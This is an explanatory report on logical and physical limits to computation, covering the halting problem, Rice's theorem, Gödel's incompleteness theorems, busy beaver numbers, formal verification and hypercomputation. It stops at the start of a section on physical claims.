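# Physical and logical impossibility: which limits on computation and prediction come from mathematics and which from physics

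## What kinds of impossibility there are and how to tell them apart

Mathematics, physics and computer science all contain results about what nobody can do. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. No signal can travel faster than light. Nobody with an ordinary computer can open a well-encrypted file by trying every key. Such limits can come from a logical contradiction, a law of nature, an unproved belief about how hard a problem is, or the speed of existing computers. The source of a limit determines what could remove it. Faster computers, for example, can overcome a limit set by machine speed but not one proved by a theorem.

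In ordinary speech, people use "cannot" for different kinds of impossibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012), a survey of the philosophy of possibility and necessity, lists ten sentences about what cannot happen. Nothing can travel faster than light, because the laws of nature rule it out. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a fast enough plane. A chess player cannot castle out of check. Each of the ten sentences is true on some reading, and a person can accept such a sentence in one sense while denying it in another.

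### Logical impossibility

Something is logically impossible when assuming that it happens leads to a contradiction, either within the assumption itself or with the definitions and axioms in use. This includes anything that conflicts with a mathematical theorem. The standard example is squaring the circle, which means using only a compass and an unmarked ruler to draw, in finitely many steps, a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. Greek geometers posed the problem, and the German mathematician Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it impossible in 1882.

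A circle of radius 1 has area π, so squaring it with ruler and compass means constructing a side of length √π. Every ruler-and-compass construction starts from given points and finds new ones where lines and circles cross. Lines have equations of the first degree and circles of the second, so the coordinates of each new point come from the old ones by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. Any number built from whole numbers this way is algebraic, meaning it solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, as √2 solves x² − 2 = 0. If the construction existed, √π would be algebraic, and so would its square, π. Lindemann proved that π is not algebraic, so the construction is impossible no matter how precisely anyone can draw.

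Lindemann's result applies only to the problem as defined. Rolling a disc half a turn along a straight line marks off a length of π times the radius, and ruler and compass can then finish the square. If an approximation is enough, one can use 355/113, which differs from π by less than one part in ten million. Neither method contradicts Lindemann's result, because rolling is not a permitted step and 355/113 is not π. Norton (2022) makes a similar point in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists* about the round square, a stock example of the impossible. A round square is a contradiction if a square must have four pointed corners. But if a square is defined as a figure with four straight sides that looks the same after a quarter turn, then on the surface of a sphere the equator is both a square and a circle.

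### Physical impossibility and possible worlds

Something is physically impossible when it conflicts with the laws of nature but not with logic, such as sending a signal faster than light. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, the energy needed to accelerate a body with mass grows without bound as its speed approaches 299,792 kilometres per second, and a faster signal would, for some observers, arrive before it was sent. But a description of a universe with faster signals need not contain a contradiction. Newton's mechanics, which physicists used for two centuries, has no top speed. *Alethic modalities* (Salmón, 2024) classifies the light-speed limit as a necessity of nature that mathematics leaves open.

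Philosophers make the relation between the two kinds precise with the idea of a possible world, a complete way that everything could have been. *Laws of Physics* (Chen, 2023) treats a possible world as a logically consistent description of spacetime and all its contents. Something is logically impossible if it happens in no possible world, and physically impossible if it happens in no possible world that obeys our laws of physics. Everything logically impossible is therefore physically impossible too, but some physically impossible things, such as faster-than-light signals, are logically possible. Many philosophers also distinguish a set of metaphysically possible worlds, which they use for claims such as that gold could not have had a different atomic number. Limits on computation and prediction do not depend on claims of that sort, so this report leaves out metaphysical necessity.

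It is hard to tell exactly which worlds are physically possible, because nobody knows the complete laws of our world. Philosophers of physics therefore usually speak of what is possible according to a given theory. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, counts a world as physically possible according to a theory if it is consistent with that theory's laws. Specifying the theory matters because general relativity, which describes gravity, contradicts the Standard Model of particle physics, so strictly speaking no world is consistent with both.

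The definition also counts as possible many things that sound impossible. In 1949 Kurt Gödel found that general relativity permits a rotating universe in which travellers can return to their own past. Quantum mechanics gives a sleeping person an extremely small but nonzero probability of levitating above the bed two seconds from now. Such an event breaks no law, although Gyenis observes that it would never occur in the whole history of the universe and that physicists often call it impossible. *Unbounded Operators, Physicality, and Modality in Quantum Theories* (2026) raises the related difficulty that consistency with the laws is not enough by itself to identify which states in a theory's mathematics are physically possible. Answers range from admitting all of them to admitting only the actual world.

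Determinism matters especially for prediction. Chen calls a theory deterministic if any two worlds that obey its laws and agree at one time agree at all times, which means the present state allows only one future. The definition doesn't require that anyone can know the present state or calculate from it, so a deterministic world may still be one that nobody can predict. Even familiar theories may not meet the definition. Gyenis recounts Norton's counterexample from Newtonian mechanics, in which a point-like ball rests on top of a specially shaped dome. Newton's equation has solutions in which the ball stays there and others in which it starts to roll at an arbitrary moment, with nothing to disturb it. The example needs a surface that can hold a ball with arbitrary force, which no real material can do.

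### The dispute over natural necessity

The simplest account of why things *must* obey the laws of nature treats this "must" as ordinary logic with the laws added as premises. A truth is naturally necessary if it follows from the laws, and an event is naturally possible if it is compatible with them. *The Varieties of (Relative) Modality* (Leech 2015) defends this account against the philosopher Kit Fine, who thinks it misses what is special about laws.

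Fine begins with a familiar case, quoted in *It is conceivable, and hence metaphysically possible* (Taillard, 2023). When one billiard ball strikes another, the second must move, yet anyone can conceive of its staying put. Taillard doubts that being conceivable is enough to make a thing possible. Fine concludes that natural necessity is its own kind of necessity and can't be defined in terms of another. He complains that the simple account, which defines natural necessity as whatever follows from the laws of nature, makes necessity too easy to establish, since any truth follows from some set of truths that contains it. In Leech's illustration, one could define "Argos necessity" as whatever follows from the truths about items in the catalogue of the British retailer Argos. Worse, the laws follow from themselves, so the account makes their necessity trivial.

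Leech answers that a kind of necessity gets its importance from the propositions it is based on. The laws of nature are of wide interest, unlike the catalogue. She also accepts that, on the simple account, the laws matter because they are laws, and that their following from themselves adds nothing to their importance. Fine finds this consequence unwelcome.

Fine also gives a more technical argument, which compares a world where bodies have mass and obey Newton's inverse-square law with one where they have "schmass" and obey an inverse-cube law. Neither set of laws requires that anything exist, so an empty world is possible under each. These two empty worlds contain the same natural facts, namely none. Yet schmass is impossible in the Newtonian empty world and possible in the other. If so, a world's natural facts do not determine what is naturally possible there.

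Leech sees no reason to think there are two empty worlds. Fine needs both the necessities and the possibilities of the populated worlds to carry over to the empty ones, and Leech considers several readings of "naturally possible" without finding one on which both do. Even if both did, she argues, there would be no conflict, because whether schmass is possible given Newton's laws and whether it is possible given the inverse-cube laws are different questions. The answer is no to the first and yes to the second. This last reply seems more persuasive. In practice, it means that a claim of physical impossibility is incomplete until we specify the laws it relies on.

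Norton rejects more of the traditional picture than either of them. He holds that only two notions of possibility are defensible, the logical and what he calls the empirical. Something is empirically possible if the evidence positively supports it, and empirically necessary if the evidence compels it. For Norton, scientific laws are just contingent truths of very broad scope, and no known law applies everywhere. General relativity fails at very small scales, and quantum theory fails where gravity is very strong. A perpetual motion machine is impossible in the sense that the collected evidence about energy makes its failure overwhelmingly likely. Gyenis objects that this cannot be what "physically possible" usually means, because a completely empty universe satisfies the dynamical laws of every fundamental theory since the seventeenth century, but our evidence rules it out. He still thinks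 Norton's notion fits the way physicists talk better than the usual one does.

These philosophers disagree about what it means for a law to be necessary, but they agree that a faster-than-light signal conflicts with relativity and that logic alone does not rule it out. That agreement is enough to sort limits into mathematical and physical ones. Norton usefully reminds us that a law used in an argument is a premise, supported by a certain amount of evidence and checked over a certain range.

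### The premise test

The practical way to identify the kind of limit is to write it as an argument that states the conclusion ("nobody can do X"), lists every premise it needs, and gives the source of each premise.

| Mark | Example of a premise | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition or theorem | π is not algebraic | Only a different definition or axiom, or an error in the proof |
| Unproved conjecture | There is no shortcut for breaking a certain cipher | The discovery of a shortcut |
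| Law of physics | No signal outruns light | Evidence against the theory, or conditions outside its range |
| Fact about our surroundings | Mars is tens of millions of kilometres away | A different place or time |
| Present technology | No aircraft crosses the Atlantic in an hour | An invention |

A derivation in physics usually needs a mark in more than one row. Chen points out that a physical theory can use mathematics without the mathematical axioms becoming laws of nature, so the algebra goes in the first row and the equation of motion in the third.

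The claim that no message from Earth can reach Mars in less than three minutes rests on three premises: a definition (travel time is distance divided by speed), a law of physics (no signal exceeds 299,792 kilometres per second) and a fact about our surroundings (on their present orbits, the two planets never come closer than about 54.6 million kilometres). Dividing the distance by the speed gives 182 seconds. The three-minute figure depends as much on where the planets are as on the law, and no law of physics requires them to be there. The claim that no astronaut can reach Mars in less than a month also depends on existing rockets, which makes it a claim about technology. Everyday limits are often more local still. Williamson remarks in *Modal Science* that from his chair he can reach his keyboard but not his bookshelves, though the laws of physics do not stop him from reaching them.

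An argument that a task is impossible is at most as certain as its least certain premise, and may be less certain. If it has five independent premises, each 90 per cent certain, the chance that all of them hold is about 59 per cent. A limit that applies more widely is not necessarily more certain. A mathematical conjecture, if true, holds in every possible world, yet we may have better reason to trust the light-speed limit, which holds only in some. If a premise turns out to be false, the argument fails, but the task may still be impossible for another reason.

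Physicists already read their own impossibility proofs, which they call no-go theorems, in this way. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem as a formal argument that a set of assumptions is jointly incompatible with certain predictions of a theory, so that at least one assumption must be given up. *Demolishing prejudices to get to the foundations* (2018) stresses that the logic counts against the assumptions taken together and does not show which one to give up. *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) argues that the theoretical framework deserves the same scrutiny as the listed assumptions, because the theorem sets boundaries only within that framework.

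The fact that everyone has failed so far does not belong on the list, because long failure is equally consistent with a theorem, a physical law and a lack of ingenuity. The physicist Hossenfelder (2010) goes further in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, arguing that nobody can settle what is ultimately possible in physics, even though a no-go theorem is one recognised reason to doubt that progress can continue.

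### From theorems to devices

Theorems about computation concern abstract objects. The most important of these is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of instructions. At each step the machine is in one of finitely many internal states. Based on that state and the symbol under the head, the table specifies the symbol to write, the direction in which to move by one cell, and the next state. The machine stops when the table has no instruction for the current state and symbol. With a suitable table, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a program on an ordinary computer can, though usually far more slowly.

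A proof that no Turing machine can perform some task is pure mathematics. The claim that no device will ever perform that task is about the physical world, and deriving it from the proof requires a linking premise, for example that a Turing machine can imitate every computing device. This example is a version of the physical Church-Turing thesis, a hypothesis about nature that would be false if some physical device could compute something no Turing machine can. It therefore counts as a physical claim, however secure the theorem is.

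Arguments about limits often go wrong in the linking premise, which people tend to leave unstated. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, gives an example from quantum physics. Bell's theorem shows that if separated particles cannot influence each other and carry their own instructions for how to respond to measurement, they cannot reproduce all the statistics that quantum mechanics predicts. Physicists often present this as a no-go theorem without further qualification. Cuffaro argues that the mathematical result becomes a no-go theorem only with additional assumptions, and that some such theorems lose their force when the question is which classical systems people can build to reproduce quantum statistics. For example, an engineer may run a cable between the two halves of the apparatus, in which case the theorem still holds but its assumption about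 separation no longer describes the device.

### Possible in principle and too slow in practice

Many tasks that a Turing machine can complete would take it impractically long. Computer scientists study how the number of steps grows with *n*, the length of the input in bits. A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely alternatives, written 0 or 1, and a string of *n* bits can take 2ⁿ different forms. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ.

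For an input of 100 bits, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps, which a machine performing a billion steps per second finishes in a thousandth of a second. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 40 trillion years on the same machine, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. Adding one bit to the input increases the *n*³ time by about 3 per cent and doubles the 2ⁿ time. The distinction between polynomial and exponential time is a rough guide to practice, since an algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to be useful.

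Waiting forty trillion years for a computation to finish involves no contradiction, because the time is finite. An exponential running time implies a physical limit only when combined with premises about how fast machines can run, how many there can be and how long they can last. Often the argument also assumes the conjecture that no polynomial-time method solves NP-hard problems in general. These problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows such a method, but the failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

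### Every instance and this instance

Many impossibility results in mathematics concern a whole class of problems, and people often misapply them to a single member. For example, no ruler-and-compass method trisects every angle, but a right angle is easy to trisect, because bisecting an angle of an equilateral triangle gives the required 30 degrees. No general method exists because some individual angles, such as 60 degrees, provably cannot be trisected. Trisecting 60 degrees would require constructing the cosine of 20 degrees, which solves the equation 8*x*³ − 6*x* − 1 = 0, and no number built from whole numbers by ordinary arithmetic and square roots solves that equation.

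A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no Turing machine answers every question in it correctly. Turing showed that the questions of whether programs stop form such a class. No single question about one program and one input is undecidable on its own, because the program either stops or does not. A machine that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" therefore gives the right answer, even if nobody can say which. For many programs, a short inspection settles the matter. Showing that a particular program's behavior cannot be settled by any analysis requires a proof about that program.

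An exponential running time normally describes a method's worst case at each input length, and the instances people meet in practice may be much easier. Cipher designers need breaking the cipher to be hard for nearly every key, because a cipher that is hard to break for one key in a million and easy for the rest protects almost nobody.

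## Deciding whether any given program will halt

The halting problem is to find a single method that can determine, from the text of any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop. Anyone who runs a program that stops will see it stop if they wait long enough, but no amount of waiting can establish that a program runs forever, because one that is still running after a year may stop the next day. Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine can solve the problem for every program and input. His proof uses only the definition of a Turing machine and elementary logic, with no premise from physics.

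### The proof

A program is a finite string of symbols, so one program can take the text of another as input, as a virus scanner does. A program can even take its own text as input, and the standard proof relies on this. Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the proof in full.

Suppose someone has built a decider, H. Given the text of any program P and any input, H stops after finitely many steps and prints "yes" if P halts on that input or "no" if P runs forever. We can then reach a contradiction in four steps.

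1. Write a new program, D, which takes the text of a program P as its input. D makes a copy of the text and runs H to find out whether P halts when P's input is its own text.
2. If H prints "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "no", D stops at once.
3. D is an ordinary program with a text of its own, so we can run D on that text.
4. If D halts, then H must have printed "no", which is wrong because D halts. If D runs forever, then H must have printed "yes", which is wrong because D runs forever.

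H therefore gives a wrong answer about D in either case, although we assumed that it is always right. No such H can exist.

The argument is called diagonal because of the pattern it makes in a table. In this invented example, each row is a program and each column is an input text.

| | Text of P₁ | Text of P₂ | Text of P₃ | Text of P₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | **halts** | runs forever | halts | halts |
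| P₂ | halts | **runs forever** | halts | runs forever |
| P₃ | halts | halts | **runs forever** | halts |
| P₄ | runs forever | halts | halts | **halts** |
| D | runs forever | halts | halts | runs forever |

D reverses every entry on the diagonal, so its results differ from every row in the table in at least one place. But a complete table has a row for every program, including D. Georg Cantor used the same pattern in the nineteenth century to show that no list contains all the real numbers. As Bédard points out, the conclusion here is different, because programs can be listed but no machine can fill in the table.

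The proof also shows where any particular halting checker fails. Suppose a checker never prints a wrong answer but sometimes prints nothing. When we build D from this checker and run D on its own text, either answer would be wrong, so the checker prints nothing and D waits forever. Anyone who follows this reasoning knows that D runs forever, although the checker cannot report it. We could add that fact to the checker by hand, but the improved checker is a different program, and it fails in the same way on a new D built from it.

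### Other questions about what programs do

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends the halting result to nearly every question about a program's output. The theorem concerns properties of the function that a program computes, meaning which output, if any, the program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

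No checker can recognise exactly the programs that add one to every whole number. Suppose one could, and we want to know whether some program P halts on an input x. We write a program, Q, that takes a number *n*, runs P on x, ignores the result, and then prints *n* + 1. If P halts on x, Q adds one to every number. If P runs forever on x, Q never reaches its last instruction and prints nothing for any *n*. Running the checker on Q would therefore tell us whether P halts on x. A machine can write Q from P and x, so the checker would give us a halting decider, which cannot exist.

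The same construction works for other properties. If a program that never prints anything lacks the property, we replace "print *n* + 1" with any program that has it. Otherwise, we use a program without the property and reverse the checker's answers.

Rice's theorem does not cover every question about a program. The length of a program's text is a property of the text, so we can tell whether it is shorter than a thousand symbols by counting them. We can also tell whether a program stops within a million steps on the input 5, which depends on its running time, by running it for up to a million steps.

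### Truths that no list of axioms can prove

In the early twentieth century the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a finite set of axioms from which all mathematical truths would follow by mechanical rules. Gödel proved in 1931 that this is impossible. His first incompleteness theorem states that any consistent formal theory capable of basic arithmetic leaves some truths about whole numbers unproved. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a machine can check whether a given text is a valid proof, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

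Bédard derives a version of Gödel's result from the halting theorem. Suppose that a theory proves only true statements, and that whenever a program runs forever, the theory contains a proof that it does. We could then find out whether a program P halts on an input x by alternating between running P on x for a little longer and checking possible texts, in order of length, for a valid proof that P runs forever on x. Eventually we would either see P halt or find a proof that it never does. This procedure would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. So if a theory proves only true statements, there is some program that runs forever on some input, but the theory cannot prove that it does.

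The assumption that the theory proves only truths can be weakened to consistency if the theory includes basic arithmetic. If a program halts, the theory can prove that it does by going through the finite run step by step. If the theory also proved that the program runs forever, it would contradict itself. So in a consistent theory of this kind, every proof that a program runs forever is correct, which is all the argument needs.

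We can always add a missing truth to the axioms. But a machine can still check proofs in the larger theory, so the same argument yields another truth that the larger theory cannot prove.

### Machines more powerful than Turing machines

In 1939, Turing imagined adding to a Turing machine an oracle, an unexplained component that correctly answers some class of questions in a single step. With an oracle for the halting problem, we could settle many mathematical questions immediately. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. We could write a program that checks these even numbers one by one and halts if it finds an exception, and then ask the oracle whether the program halts.

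But the oracle decides halting only for ordinary Turing machines. No machine equipped with the oracle can decide halting for all machines equipped with it, and the proof is the same as before. If an oracle machine H could do this, we could build an oracle machine D that copies its input, runs H on the two copies and does the opposite of what H's answer says D's input would do. A more powerful oracle could decide halting for these machines, but the halting problem for machines using that oracle would again be undecidable for them, and so on without end.

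The diagonal argument applies to any class of machines that meets two conditions. First, each machine has a finite description that machines in the class can take as input. Second, for every machine in the class, the class also contains a machine that copies its input, runs the original machine on both copies, and then loops if the answer is "yes" and stops if it is "no". No class that meets these conditions contains a machine that decides halting for the whole class. Neither condition involves speed, materials or laws of nature, so this result holds whatever the physics of the world.

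Bédard quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the laws of physics alone, not pure mathematics, determine what computers can compute. This seems right about which machines can exist, including whether any physical device can do more than a Turing machine. But once physics has fixed the class of possible machines, logic is enough to show that if the class meets the two conditions, its members cannot decide their own halting.

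Some useful classes of programs do not meet the conditions. In certain programming languages, the number of times a loop repeats must be fixed before the loop begins, and a program cannot call itself. Every program in such a language halts, so a decider for the language can print "yes" each time. The diagonal argument fails because no program in the language can loop forever. But these languages cannot express some functions that a Turing machine can compute.

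### Machines with finite memory

Real computers also fall outside the theorem, because they have finite memory. A machine with *n* bits of memory, counting every bit that can affect what it does next, has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If it is deterministic and receives no further input, its present state determines the next one. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must return to an earlier state, and from there it will repeat the same cycle forever.

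We can therefore always decide whether such a machine halts by simulating it for up to 2ⁿ steps. If it has not stopped by then, it never will. The simulation needs *n* bits for the machine's state, about *n* bits for the step counter and some memory for the simulating program, so the decider needs a little more than twice the memory of the machine it examines. The argument does not apply to a Turing machine, which has unlimited tape and can run forever without repeating a configuration.

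The diagonal argument still limits the size of a decider for finite machines. If a decider for all *n*-bit machines fitted into *n* bits with room for the copying and the loop, D would also be an *n*-bit machine, and the contradiction would return. The decider therefore has to be larger than at least some of the machines it decides about.

For a machine with 10 bits, the method takes at most 1,024 steps. For 400 bits, or 50 bytes, the limit is 2⁴⁰⁰, about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ steps. That is more than the 10¹²⁰ operations that one physicist estimates the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. A computer that simulates a billion steps per second would need about 8 × 10¹⁰³ years to run that many. The decider for this machine would fit into little more than 100 bytes, but nobody could run it to the end. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has 128 billion bits, and its number of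 possible states has about 39 billion digits.

For 400 bits the theorem no longer applies, but physics limits the number of operations that anything in our universe can carry out. That limit makes counting to 2⁴⁰⁰ hopeless, but it does not rule out a faster method. Many 400-bit machines are easy to analyse without running them. The general problem is NP-hard, and computer scientists believe it is harder still, but the claim that no fast method works for *every* machine with limited memory depends on an unproved conjecture.

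### Busy beavers

In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver game, which provides a way to measure how large a Turing machine must be before it becomes hard to determine whether it halts. Among all Turing machines with *n* internal states and two symbols, 0 and 1, some run forever when started on a tape filled with zeros, and others halt. The busy beaver number S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

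For any given *n* there are finitely many *n*-state machines, so S(*n*) is a definite whole number. But no Turing machine can compute S(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, we could decide whether any *n*-state machine halts from a blank tape by running it for S(*n*) steps. If it had not halted by then, it never would. That would solve the halting problem, because we can build any input into the machine.

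The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó thought that finding the fourth was "entirely hopeless" (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, 2025), but Allen Brady published a proof of it in 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and a year later Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the record. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved it in 2024, and the computer program Coq checked the entire proof.

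A five-state machine has ten entries in its table, one for each combination of state and symbol, and each entry has 21 options. This gives 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, machines. The collaborators reduced the number to 181,385,789 by leaving out machines that differ from others only in irrelevant ways, such as the names of their states. The machines that halt were easy to identify, because each halts within 47,176,870 steps, which a computer can simulate quickly. The hard part was proving that the remaining machines never halt.

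Most of these proofs use the same idea. A configuration is the machine's state, the contents of the tape and the position of the head. To show that a machine never halts, one looks for a set of configurations that includes the starting configuration, includes no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. The machine can then never leave the set, so it never halts. Suppose, for example, that whenever a machine in state A reads a 0, it writes a 1, moves right and stays in state A. The set could be every configuration in which the machine is in state A with only zeros under the head and to its right.

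The collaborators wrote programs, called deciders, that search for sets like this automatically. By the halting theorem, no such program can work for all machines, but together the deciders handled all but 13 of the five-state machines. The collaborators proved individually that those 13 never halt. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many to simulate one by one, before it settles into a repeating pattern.

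### Six states

Nobody knows the value of S(6), but it is greater than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8, the current lower bound, which a contributor known as mxdys established in June 2025 (BusyBeaverWiki, *BB(6)*). The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰, or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The bound comes from three towers of tens. The first has eight tens, the second has as many tens as the value of the first, and the third, whose value is the bound, has as many tens as the value of the second. Even the far smaller bound from 2022 was so large that someone who carved a digit into every atom in the universe would run out of atoms before making measurable progress in writing it down (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

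At six states, running a machine is no longer a practical way to confirm even that it halts. The record machine halts, but no device anyone could build would reach its last step by carrying out all the others. Mxdys had to prove mathematically what the machine does over enormous stretches of its run.

At the end of October 2026, 608 six-state machines remained undecided, with equivalent machines counted once. Whether one of them, Antihydra, halts is a short problem in arithmetic. A sequence starts at 8, and each later number is the previous one multiplied by 3/2 and rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. A score starts at zero, rises by 2 for each even number in the sequence and falls by 1 for each odd one. Antihydra halts if the score ever drops below zero. If even and odd numbers turn up about equally often, the score rises by half a point per step on average,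 and after a long climb it is extremely unlikely to fall below zero. BusyBeaverWiki therefore lists Antihydra as "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously". But the sequence is not random, and nobody has proved that it contains enough even numbers to keep the score from ever dropping below zero.

Slightly larger machines can encode well-known mathematical problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Proving the value of S(25) would require settling whether this machine halts, so it is at least as hard as proving or disproving the conjecture.

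### Where standard set theory fails

No single formal theory can prove every true statement about halting, so each theory must fail at some number of states. Researchers have found a number that is certainly large enough for ZF to fail, where ZF is the standard set of axioms for set theory, named after Ernst Zermelo and Abraham Fraenkel. Nearly all of ordinary mathematics can be derived from ZF and the axiom of choice, and adding that axiom does not change whether a proof of non-halting exists.

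The method is to build a machine that goes through all possible proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, there is no such proof and the machine runs forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so ZF cannot prove that the machine runs forever. ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S(*n*), where *n* is the machine's number of states. If it could, it could also prove that the machine never halts, by combining that value with a record showing that the machine does not halt in its first S(*n*) steps.

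Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit machine whose behavior ZF cannot settle. It had 7,910 states and was based on a different statement, which the logician Harvey Friedman had announced was unprovable. Stefan O'Rear reduced the number to 748 the same year. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record stood at 432 states from August 2025 until October 2026, when four improvements within eleven days lowered it to 215. Two of the four discoverers used ChatGPT, and the last three machines have computer-checked proofs that people wrote with help from Claude, Anthropic's language model.

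ZF therefore cannot prove the busy beaver value for 215 or more states, assuming that it is consistent and proves no false statements about halting. It can prove the value for five states, because the 2024 proof uses no technique beyond ZF. The smallest number of states for which ZF cannot prove the value is somewhere from 6 to 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is at most 20. After the six-state record of June 2025, he commented under his blog post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his estimate.

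Other theories have their own thresholds. For Peano arithmetic, a weaker theory that deals only with whole numbers, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) announced a machine with 372 states in February. The ZF record has since fallen below 372, and it applies to Peano arithmetic too, because the weaker theory also cannot settle a machine that halts exactly if ZF is inconsistent. In November a contributor used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find a machine with 192 states that halts exactly if New Foundations is inconsistent, as theHigherGeometer (2026) relays from the project's monthly report. New Foundations is an alternative set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. This machine doesn't lower the threshold for ZF, because ZF can prove that New Foundations is consistent.

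S(215) is still a particular whole number, and it is computable because some program prints it. The result shows that nobody can prove from the ZF axioms which number it is. Somebody who adds the axiom that ZF is consistent can immediately prove that the 215-state machine runs forever. To establish the value of S(215), they would still have to determine which of the other 215-state machines halt, and some of those cases may require further axioms.

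### Proving things about particular programs

Programmers rarely need to know whether an *arbitrary* program halts, only whether the one they have written does what they intended, and they usually have some idea why it should. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers repeatedly replaces the pair (*a*, *b*) with *b* and the remainder when *a* is divided by *b*, and stops when the remainder is zero. Each remainder is smaller than the one before and none is negative, so the method must stop. This argument covers infinitely many inputs without conflicting with the halting theorem or Rice's theorem.

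Formal verification applies the same kind of reasoning to real software, with a computer checking every step. Proving that a program never reaches a bad state can involve finding a set of states that the program cannot leave and that contains no bad ones, as the busy beaver researchers did for machines that never halt. For a long time this work was extremely expensive. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the central program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for each line of code.

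AI has since made such proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and sometimes had to repair the code before the proof could succeed. Sources differ on the total length of the proofs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the figure in its title, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) mentions a billion lines.

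The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Such tests can find crashes but can't rule them out. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of 100 bytes, so no computer could try them all. The new proofs cover every input up to a set size. For example, they show that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any of these inputs.

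We do not have to trust the language model that writes such a proof. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, a small, separately verified program rejects every invalid proof, and the model has to try again. This works because a program can always finish checking a proof, even though no program can always find a proof or determine that none exists.

The checker cannot detect when someone has proved the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a proof covers only a particular model of the software and a particular specification, the formal statement of what the software should do. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, writing good specifications becomes the main difficulty. Keles is optimistic about the technique but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. For instance, an image-decoding library could be proved free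 of memory errors and still produce the wrong picture.

Another approach is to run only programs that a checker has approved. Linux does this with small programs that users load into its kernel. It analyses each program before running it and rejects it unless the analysis shows that it will finish and will access only permitted memory. If the analysis is sound, every accepted program is safe in this sense. For a general-purpose programming language, Rice's theorem implies that a sound checker will also reject some safe programs, which programmers then have to rewrite in a form it can approve.

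## Using a black hole to finish an endless computation

The halting theorem is about Turing machines. Physics determines whether it also limits every device anyone could build. Several physicists and philosophers have described hypercomputers, hypothetical devices that would compute something no Turing machine can. In the most developed proposal, a computer runs forever outside a rotating black hole while an observer falls in and learns the result in a finite time.

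### What Church and Turing claimed in 1936

In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did long calculations by following fixed rules. Duwell explains in *Physics and Computation* that Turing designed his machine as a simplified description of such a person. The machine writes symbols in the cells of its tape, as a person writes them in the squares of a sheet of paper. It reads one cell at a time, much as a person can take in only a few symbols at a glance. For example, most people would have to count the digits to tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999. The machine's finitely many internal states correspond to the person's states of mind.

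The American logician Alonzo Church had defined the calculable functions differently, and Turing proved that the two definitions agree. The original Church-Turing thesis states that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time could compute by following a finite list of exact instructions, without using insight. Duwell considers the thesis almost a definition of calculating by rule. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) find the evidence for it more than sufficient, but they agree with Turing that nobody can prove it mathematically, because every argument for it ultimately rests on intuition.

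Philosophers disagree about whether Turing also had machines in mind. Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, thinks he did, and points out that in 1947 Turing described a "rule of thumb" process and a "machine process" as synonymous. But Turing's main argument for the thesis relies on the limits of human memory and attention, so whatever he intended, it gives no reason to think that every physical device has the same limits.

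### Three claims about physical systems

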